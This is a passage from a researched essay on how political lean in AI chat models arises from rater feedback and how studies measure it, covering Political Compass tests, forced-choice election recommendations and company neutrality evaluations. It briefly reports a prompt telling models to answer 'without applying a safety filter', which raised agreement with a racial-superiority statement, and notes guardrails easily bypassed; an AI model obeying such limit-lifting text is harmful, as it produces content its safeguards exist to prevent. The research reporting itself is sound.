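The effect of raters' politics is easier to isolate with simulated raters. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on survey questions from the Pew Research Center. A simulated group of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans provided the ratings for one model, and a group with the reverse proportions provided them for the other. The models were trained with direct preference optimisation, which rests on the same two formulas but does not need a separate reward model.

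The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies chose different answers 41 percent of the time for Qwen, the smallest of the three models, 21 percent for GPT-OSS and 12 percent for Mistral. Some of these differences may be chance, because the study had no pairs trained on the same mix of ratings. But chance doesn't explain their direction well. The researchers trained each model five times, and in every run the copy trained mainly on Democrats' ratings gave answers that Democrats favoured more.

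The lean sometimes spread to topics the models had received no ratings on. When Törnberg and colleagues left a whole subject area out of training, Qwen still showed at least two thirds of the political gap. Mistral did so reliably only on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's results varied with the topic and question format. A few partisan ratings on immigration could therefore affect what a model says about taxes, but this seems to depend on the model.

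Harder training widened the differences, as the formula for the tuned policy predicts. Under gentler training, the Qwen models disagreed on only 3.1 percent of the questions and the Mistral models on 3.8 percent. More ratings also widened the differences in a single test with an even smaller Qwen model. The two copies disagreed on 21 percent of questions with ten simulated raters per question and on 33 percent with 50.

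Törnberg and colleagues call the 90–10 split a stress test, and their simulated raters were more partisan than real ones. Each simulated Democrat always preferred the available answer with the most support among Democrats, even if many Democrats disagreed with it. The simulated raters also had no guideline. The experiment shows what happens to a model if the ratings are partisan, but not how partisan the ratings are when real people are told not to take sides.

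The result matters most for feedback from users, who have read no guidelines. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did, and Claude less often. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offered people a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If each company tunes its model on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge politically even though every company's guidelines require neutrality.

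Mixing the feedback largely prevents this. In the test with the smallest model, the disagreement between the two copies fell from 32 percent to under 4 percent when both learned from the whole survey population. Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so it is unclear whether any of them needs or already uses this remedy.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether a rater's own politics count as an error depends on the rater's role. Coyne describes three roles. In the first, raters are an extension of the designers, so a rater who departs from what the designers would have said has made a mistake. In the second, raters supply *evidence*, either about facts or about what the public thinks. In the third, raters have *authority*, meaning that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

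Coyne doesn't work through a neutrality guideline, but his account has fairly clear implications for one:

| Role | Who should rate | What "be neutral" asks of the rater | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Apply the company's idea of neutrality | Mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Judge whether the answer reflects the evidence | Mostly error |
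| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Judge whether people would find the answer neutral | Information to keep |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Help decide whether and how the model should be neutral | A conflict to settle fairly |

OpenAI's instruction to avoid taking a position on controversial topics fits extension best, because the company has decided what the model should do and raters have to recognise which topics are controversial. Under authority, whether the model should take positions would be among the questions for raters to decide, so the company could not issue that instruction in advance.

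Coyne recommends giving raters authority over political controversies. His example is whether a model should say who won the American presidential election of 2020 or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy, on which the public should have a say. One objection is that a representative group might vote for refusal and so keep a true answer from everyone. Coyne allows that the raters' discretion may have limits, but does not say what they should be in this case.

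No individual rater has this kind of authority. Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Screening raters for agreement with the company's researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is incompatible with such an arrangement. If a company screened its raters this way and also described them as the voice of the public, it would seem to share responsibility for a political lean while keeping control of it. The developer should arguably keep some responsibility anyway, and Coyne counts this in favour of extension.

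When developers confuse the roles, a model can end up ignoring minority preferences that it ought to take into account, which Coyne calls majoritarian collapse. He traces this to methods that suit extension, such as removing raters who often disagree with the rest and averaging out minority views as noise. If conservatives are a minority among the raters, their objections to the wording of an answer on abortion may look like poor work, and the developer may stop hiring the people who raise them.

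Coyne's main remedy is to collect different kinds of judgement separately. Experts would rate accuracy, for example, and a representative sample would decide how the model should handle political disputes. He acknowledges that somebody must still decide how much weight each kind gets. A representative sample also wouldn't be enough if the developer optimised hard for its average preference. If 40 percent of the public preferred one of two answers and the sample reflected this perfectly, a model tuned with β = 0.1 would give that answer less than 2 percent of the time.

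## Measuring lean with questionnaires and forced choices

The most direct way to measure a chat model's political lean is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Researchers did this within two months of ChatGPT's release, and the method remains popular because it produces a numerical score. But raters have rewarded chat models for not taking sides, and most questionnaires have no score for an answer that describes both sides. Researchers therefore usually tell the model to pick one of the options, which makes the test a forced choice, and much of the dispute over the results is about this instruction.

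### How 62 answers become a score

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, a website that has barely changed since 2001. It presents 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The site converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and 10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

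The site does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting weights to the coordinates the site returned. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for a social one.

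One of the propositions is "The freer the market, the freer the people", and agreeing with it is a right-wing answer. Suppose it has the average economic weight, the four options are evenly spaced, and a model is somewhat more likely to disagree than to agree:

| Answer | Points on the economic axis | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −0.555 | 10% | −0.056 |
| Disagree | −0.185 | 50% | −0.093 |
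| Agree | +0.185 | 35% | +0.065 |
| Strongly agree | +0.555 | 5% | +0.028 |

A researcher who can read the model's probabilities, as Debevc and colleagues did, adds up the last column and records −0.056. If only the most likely answer is visible, the recorded score is −0.185, more than three times as far to the left, even though the model was split 60 to 40.

Different sets of answers can also produce the same total. Under the same assumptions, a model scores about −3.3 whether it gives mild left-wing answers to all 18 economic propositions or strong left-wing answers to 12 and strong right-wing answers to six. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the second pattern, in which a model's strong positions on different issues offset each other and produce a moderate average.

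### ChatGPT's first scores

In one of the earliest studies, posted in January 2023, Hartmann and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation" (quoted in Brookings' *The politics of AI*). According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), a review of such tests, Hartmann's team typed the prompts into ChatGPT by hand, told it to answer only with one of four options, and got scores of around −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis.

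*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's attitudes stayed stable when the original prompt was repeated once, and in one run each with the order reversed, the formality changed, the propositions negated and the text translated into Spanish.

Debevc and colleagues recovered the weights needed to check whether Hartmann's scores for ChatGPT could be noise. Random answers typically score within about 2.0 points of zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis (one standard deviation). Hartmann's scores are roughly three and a half and four times those distances from zero. Ticking the same box every time would not produce them either, because the left-wing and right-wing economic propositions would cancel out, giving an economic score of zero. ChatGPT's answers must therefore have depended on what the propositions said. But five extra runs are too few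 to show how much the score changes with the wording.

Other studies soon agreed on the direction, but not all of them were independent. David Rozado reported a score of about −5 on both axes in February 2023. A student thesis reported the same score that month, but Röttger and colleagues note that it had taken the result from Rozado. Rozado later gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chat models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), because any single test is open to criticism. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both versions of ChatGPT on the libertarian left of the Political Compass.

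All of these scores depend on where the website places the centre. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT with people instead. Its researchers asked ChatGPT to place itself on a left–right scale and to answer 16 questions about the environment, civil rights, inequality and the size of government. They then looked up where people with similar answers stood in the European Social Survey. ChatGPT's answers resembled those of people further left than where it had placed itself.

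In April 2023, Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested ChatGPT with pairs of opposing political statements, instructing it to consider only facts and reply "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT supported the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right and did not support the opposite. It gave similarly consistent left-leaning answers on semi-automatic weapons, single-payer healthcare and taxes on high incomes. But it answered "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income is good policy and to the statement that it is bad policy. It also answered "Not support" to both statements on stand-your-ground gun laws and on intervening abroad to promote democracy.

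Brookings treats these pairs as contradictions, and warns that someone who tested only one statement from a pair would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had a coherent view. A more charitable reading is that answering "Not support" to both statements was the closest ChatGPT could come to declining in that format, since the prompt asked whether facts supported each statement, and facts alone arguably do not settle whether a basic income is good policy. On this reading, the abortion result is the odd one, because ChatGPT treated a claim about what ought to be a right as something facts could support.

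### The Motoki study and its critics

A paper by Motoki and colleagues brought the subject to the Washington Post and Forbes later in 2023. They also used a set of 62 propositions. They put dozens of them into one prompt and asked for a list giving each proposition, the model's choice, and the choices an average Democrat and an average Republican would make. They sampled the answers many times. The model never refused, and in the vast majority of cases its choice matched the one it gave for the average Democrat.

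This design doesn't need a neutral point on the questionnaire, because it measures only which party the model resembles. Its weakness is that the model also produced the Democratic and Republican answers used for comparison. If it misrepresented Republican views, the measured gap would be wrong too.

AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised a more basic objection. Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 questions to ChatGPT itself, without forcing a choice:

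| Response | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to give an opinion | 33 | 52 |
| Said it had no opinions, then gave a view anyway | 5 | 5 |
| Answered directly | 24 | 5 |

When ChatGPT had to choose from a list of options, both versions answered directly about 80 percent of the time. The forced-choice format produced most of this apparent willingness to take sides, at least in GPT-4.

The table may slightly overstate how often ChatGPT avoided taking sides, because Narayanan and Kapoor counted an answer as a refusal if it reported the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists. An answer that tells the user what economists generally believe about free markets can lean as much as a stated opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures also show only how often ChatGPT gave an opinion, not which way the opinions leaned.

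The most damaging finding came from Colin Fraser, whom they cite in an update. When he reversed the order of the two parties in the prompt, the model's choices matched the Republican's most of the time. He also found strong evidence that the model began to answer every question the same way partway down the long list. A result that flips with the order of the parties can't be evidence of a preference for either one.

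Most of these criticisms don't apply to Hartmann's study. It used ChatGPT, had no party columns to reverse, and checked the effect of proposition order at least once. But like Motoki's study, it instructed the model to choose.

### What a forced choice removes

GPT-4's 52 refusals are roughly what OpenAI's instruction to avoid taking positions should produce, since a rater who followed it would rate highly most of the answers that Narayanan and Kapoor counted as refusals. Researchers who force a choice tell the model not to give the kind of answer that raters rewarded.

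Chat models often obey demands for a fixed format, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a plausible reason. A user who makes such a demand often wants to feed the answer into another program, which would break if it received a paragraph about differing viewpoints, so OpenAI has probably trained its models to follow format instructions closely. When those instructions conflict with the neutrality rule, models in these tests usually follow the format.

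The tuning formula shows how large the effect can be. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the tuned model almost always gave the balanced answer C. If a researcher rules out C and nothing else changes, the odds between the one-sided answers A and B stay at about 58 to 1, and the questionnaire would record A 98 percent of the time. The same model would almost never answer A to an open question, so the guideline would appear to work there but fail on the questionnaire.

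In real models, the instruction to choose can change the preference between A and B, because it is part of the prompt. A forced choice also doesn't show whether raters introduced a preference or the model already had it, so some researchers give the questionnaires to base models too.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and found most of the guardrails easy to get around, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. A study that leaves out refusals will have the least data on the models that follow a neutrality rule most strictly. If such a model answers five of 62 questions and all five answers lean left, dropping the 57 refusals makes it look completely partisan.

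### How stable the scores are

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues measured how much a Political Compass score depends on how researchers administer the test. They used eight publicly downloadable models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, introduction, instruction, answer labels and option order, and repeated this at three levels of numerical precision.

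The left-libertarian lean remained in the larger models. In the largest Gemma model, 71 percent of the economic answers leaned left and 70 percent of the social answers leaned libertarian, compared with 67 and 69 percent in the largest Qwen model. A model whose answers were unrelated to the propositions would score 50 percent. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50 percent, and its coordinates were close to zero. It would look like a moderate on the website's chart, although its answers had no detectable connection with the questions.

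The size of the lean is much less certain than its direction. Changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, compared with an average economic score of −2.73 for a middle-sized Gemma model. Option order can matter more. A model that always picks the first option on the standard list, whatever the proposition, ends up 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues cancelled out this order effect by averaging over reversed orders, which the early studies mostly did not do.

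One introduction told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing, the introduction moved their social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. Agreement with a proposition about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a scale with three steps from end to end. The introduction seems to have made the models more inclined to agree with statements, which the questionnaire scored as a change in political lean.

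Another variation, which comes close to a neutrality guideline, prompted the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist. On economic propositions, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share that pointed left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. On social propositions, the direction barely changed. The instruction moved the coordinates towards the centre mainly by making the answers milder. If a rater guideline works the same way, it could produce a model that sounds moderate but still favours the same side most of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the instruction was given in a prompt and not through training.

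Röttger and colleagues had questioned how robust forced-choice scores are. Debevc and colleagues' study offers a test, because their models wrote an answer in ordinary prose before matching it to one of the four options. The scores moved about 0.7 points further left and further towards the libertarian end, whereas they should have moved towards the centre if the forced choice had created the lean. However, only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison, and the difference could be chance. Qwen models that reasoned at length before answering gave steadier scores, but these were 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, so they aren't necessarily a better estimate of the same position.

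Even here, the models eventually had to choose. Also, none of the eight was a commercial assistant like ChatGPT, whose refusals were the main point in dispute.

### Nearly 500 American elections

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, gave two current commercial models a forced-choice test on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections. For almost every congressional and governor's race it tested, Convovo asked the models whom to vote for, requested one name, and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The models could search the web. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92 percent.

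Those percentages leave out the refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's public data for the main sample of 479 races, with three answers per race from each model. The counts work out as follows:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

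GPT named a Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66 percent. Both models refused more than a fifth of the requests despite the instruction not to hedge. Their choices still differed widely, and they agreed on a candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

The local electorate had limited influence on the models' choices. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The prompt named the race but said nothing else about the voter, so the models could not base their choices on the user's priorities.

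A figure like 97 percent shows how consistently a model chooses one side, and a model with a mild preference could reach it as well as one with a strong preference. Candidates of the same party hold similar positions from one district to the next, so a model that found the Democratic positions on healthcare only slightly better could still choose the Democrat in nearly every race.

The models also differed in what they searched for. GPT looked more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican opponent. Grok's answers cited a Christian conservative voter guide 39 percent of the time and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23 percent of the time.

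At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh therefore repeated 30 of the races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok refused in 27 races and picked a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT had mostly made its choice before any search and that Grok's choice depended on its search terms and the sources it found.

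The conclusion about GPT is well supported, since GPT leaned the same way with and without web search. The test doesn't fully support the conclusion about Grok, which gave only three answers without search, too few to show whether it still leaned. A larger run has the same problem. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and that this run, too, both switched off search and supplied the names, so either change could have caused the refusals. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. If these were standing instructions from Grok's developer, they may have affected the searches.

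Sources alone can plausibly decide which party a model recommends. In an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to users with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could access.

### Hidden preference or artificial test?

The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused when Convovo asked them the same question. In OpenAI's main reply, a spokesperson said that the study had tested a developer interface with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that this "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions".

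Researchers at Princeton have good evidence for OpenAI's side of the argument. Before the election, they had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT questions from their own accounts, including whom to vote for given a particular priority. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Fairly few people seek such advice, too. In a Pew survey that IBTimes UK cites, 8 percent of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40 percent of those, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted help with choosing.

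But OpenAI's reply covers only its own app. Other companies build products on the developer interface, and their users get whatever restraint those companies add. Users of the apps can also get past a refusal without meaning to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options in the mayoral race. Claude told her to vote for Karen Bass. Because she had explained what she wanted, the answer isn't evidence of a political lean in Claude, but it does show that a chat model can name a candidate in an everyday conversation. Parikh says simple prompts also got recommendations from the ChatGPT and Grok apps, and that these largely matched his earlier results.

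Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user can override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction, and an order to name one candidate arguably counts as one. Usually the user chooses the side, for example by asking for a conservative or a socialist argument. Convovo's prompt required the model to pick a side without specifying which, and the Spec's rules on objectivity give a rater or model grader little help in deciding which name would have been right. A refusal would be the safest answer to prefer, but OpenAI has also told its models not to be evasive.

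The Princeton team repeated its test about a week after the vote, with 167 people and the questions in the past tense. ChatGPT was free to hedge, but it now named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers when asked whom the user should have voted for. Most of the candidates were Democrats. Personalisation does not explain these answers, since they were equally common with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and off. The results reported on CITP Blog do not show whether the change of tense or the end of the election made the difference. ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonpartisan source of voting information that had appeared in 78 percent of its voting advice before the election.

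Thirty-four answers is a small sample, and some of the priorities in the questions, such as the cost of childcare, are Democratic campaign issues. Still, the answers lean the same way as GPT's forced choices in Convovo's test, and they came from ordinary accounts. That favours the view that a forced choice can reveal a real preference that trained refusals usually hide. Users rarely saw that preference in this form, in about one answer in 18 after the election and one in 288 before it.

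## Measuring lean in ordinary answers

People usually ask chat models open questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty, or want help with tasks such as writing a letter to the editor. They rarely make the model pick from a list of options, so it can describe both sides, argue for one or decline. Since 2025, researchers, journalists and model developers have tested models on requests like these. A judge has to read each answer and decide whether it leans. The tests use different judges, from members of the public to language models, and they check different clauses of the rater guidelines. OpenAI's models were rated the most slanted in two of the tests and the most neutral in another.

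### Open questions judged by the public

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each.

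The test checks the clause in OpenAI's 2023 guidelines under which ChatGPT should describe some viewpoints instead of choosing the correct one. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats perceived a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

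A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because an execution cannot be undone. Its answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. Hall reports in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that readers judged an answer from Amazon's Nova to be fairly right-leaning, so they did not see every answer as left-leaning.

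The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. One of Google's models then gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and noted that the states remain divided. With this instruction, the models' answers used words like "balance" and "complex" more often. Readers found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and the Polarization Research Lab says that perceived slant fell particularly among Republicans. This part of the study comes closest to testing a neutrality guideline, although the researchers gave the instruction in a prompt and did not train the models on it.

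The neutral answers may have been more balanced or just more hesitant. When Debevc and colleagues told a model to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder but mostly still leaned the same way. A survey respondent might well mistake a mild answer for a neutral one.

OpenAI responded to the study with a statement, and the researchers replied that they had measured perceptions, not the company's motives. They told Fox Business for *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that, whatever the reasons, "the models look left-slanted to users by default". The survey can support that claim about perception, but Hall concedes that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics on which people mostly disagree about values, but a survey on vaccines would have it.

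### Counting the arguments for each side

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. This checks the same clause on viewpoints, by looking at an answer's content and not at readers' impressions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

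| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in the other 57 percent. GPT-5.5 argued only for the right in one answer. Arya's result is the oddest, because the right-wing platform Gab says it built the model with "conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. On transgender rights, it argued only for the right, and its answer matched Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, which is possible, but a single topic is weak evidence for it.

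The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and only the large gaps in the table deserve much weight.

An answer with even one brief argument for the other side is apparently not classed as "only left". OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter, since under it each view should get attention in proportion to its support. Counting arguments can also reward false balance. When models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini gave an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model would have to distort something to pass.

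### Questions that already take a side

Users often put their own politics into their questions. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test built around this, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, which are neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

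The judge is GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It lists the problems it finds on five axes and then gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Most of the axes correspond to an instruction OpenAI has given its raters or models:

| Axis | What the grader penalises | Closest written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Don't affiliate with one side (2023) |
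| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view when the user did not ask for one side | Describe the viewpoints of people and movements (2023) |
| Political refusals | Declining without a valid reason | Normally discuss "culture war" topics (2023) |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's stance | Don't treat a user's politics as a request for a slant (2026) |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example with scare quotes | No direct equivalent |

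OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Among its older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standards did not score zero.

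The score also doesn't measure which way a model leans. A model that flatters angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly without leaning either way. OpenAI's only finding about direction is that charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This fits the left lean found in other tests, provided the two sets of prompts are equally provocative. That is hard to guarantee, because the liberal prompt about the border mentions dying children and the conservative one doesn't.

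OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1 percent of the political responses could show signs of bias under this estimate.

### One pair worked by hand

A rater who compares answers to a request for a poem about Trump doesn't see how the model answers the same request about Biden. Anthropic addressed this in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers in each pair together. The test checks whether the model follows the clause on arguing equally well for either side.

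Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that Democratic healthcare policy is better for families, and the other asks for the same essay about Republican policy. The model writes three developed paragraphs for the Democrats. For the Republicans it writes four bullet points and adds that critics expect some people to lose their insurance. The grader might return these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

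| Question for the grader | Democratic essay | Republican essay |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pair even-handed? | 0.20 (one value for both) | 0.20 (one value for both) |
| Does the answer acknowledge the other side? | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the published code for the test, converts every probability to a yes or no using a cutoff of 0.5. The pair therefore fails on even-handedness, one of its two answers counts as acknowledging the other side, and neither counts as a refusal. The model's even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

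Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, so about 81 of its 1,350 pairs failed. The score would be the same whether Republicans got the worse answer in all 81 or each party did in about 40. To measure lean, a researcher could count +1 for each failed pair in which the left got the better answer and −1 for each in which the right did, then divide the total by the number of pairs. The first case would give +0.06 and the second about zero. The cutoff also treats a pair with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, so a model that gave one side slightly better essays every time could score 100 percent.

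Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94. Anthropic regards these four as similar. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66 percent.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 34 percent for Grok. Anthropic treats a higher figure as a good sign. But in OpenAI's 2023 example, ChatGPT was supposed to write the argument for fossil fuels "without qualifiers", and a rater following it would mark many of these answers down. The published percentage also combines both sides, so a model could reach 35 percent by qualifying 70 percent of its conservative essays and none of its liberal ones, the kind of treatment conservatives complained about in 2023.

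In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This is an improvement for a user who wants to understand a dispute, but a hindrance for one preparing one side of a debate.

### Essays, speeches and captions on Swedish issues

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, by a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, covers the widest range of writing. The researchers took 97 issues from Swedish online voter guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each issue with 77 tasks, including policy briefs, speeches and Instagram captions. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Each of the six models received 24,717 prompts, for a total of 148,302.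 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. It labelled fewer than 1 percent as refusals.

When given neutral prompts, which again test the clause on viewpoints, GPT produced neutral or ambivalent texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 issues. Gemini reached that level on 43 issues, Claude on 31 and Grok on nine. On 50 issues, most of Grok's texts argued only in favour of the proposal.

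The other two versions test the clause on writing an argument for X. When told to argue against a proposal, all six models did so at least 97 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 93 percent when told to argue for one.

To give a model a position on an issue, the researchers scored its texts from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con" and took the average. For a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position is

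$$\frac{2(11) + 1 - 17 - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok's score of −0.46 combines 11 wholly supportive texts with 20 wholly opposed ones, so it doesn't indicate consistently mild opposition. The model could write for either side, depending on the task.

The other models' positive scores are harder to interpret. These models also averaged +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, a repeal conservatives want, and +0.63 for immediately deporting foreigners who commit minor offences. No model opposed any proposal in most of its neutral-prompt texts. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that argues for the euro is following the prompt. The researchers warn that "pro" means only agreement with the proposal as written.

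Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same wording. Grok opposed a third gender, which the others supported, and it supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act far more strongly than they did, at +1.92. It also favoured imprisoning children and banning burqas and niqabs in public more than the others did. Grok took the more conservative position each time, whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting it.

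The researchers then measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on the 97 voter-guide issues. This measurement is relevant to the clause about not affiliating with a party. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement of the results, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researcher Bastiaan Bruinsma says that the models cannot be said to support any party.

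The distances support that cautious statement better than they support the headline. Parties can score only ±1 or ±2 on an issue, while a perfectly neutral model scores 0. The model's distance from a party is 1 where the party answers mildly and 2 where it answers strongly, whichever side the party takes, so the nearest party is the one with the mildest answers. This may partly explain why GPT, the most neutral writer, was almost equally close to the Center Party and the Social Democrats. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals because it follows their wording can also end up in the middle without writing a balanced text.

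### Human and model judges

Language models graded the texts in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Swedish tests. A model can read 148,000 texts, which would be too expensive to have a panel of people do, but a model that misjudges slant will do so at the same scale. The Swedish researchers drew a sample of 540 texts for two people to code independently, but had not finished that check when they posted the paper.

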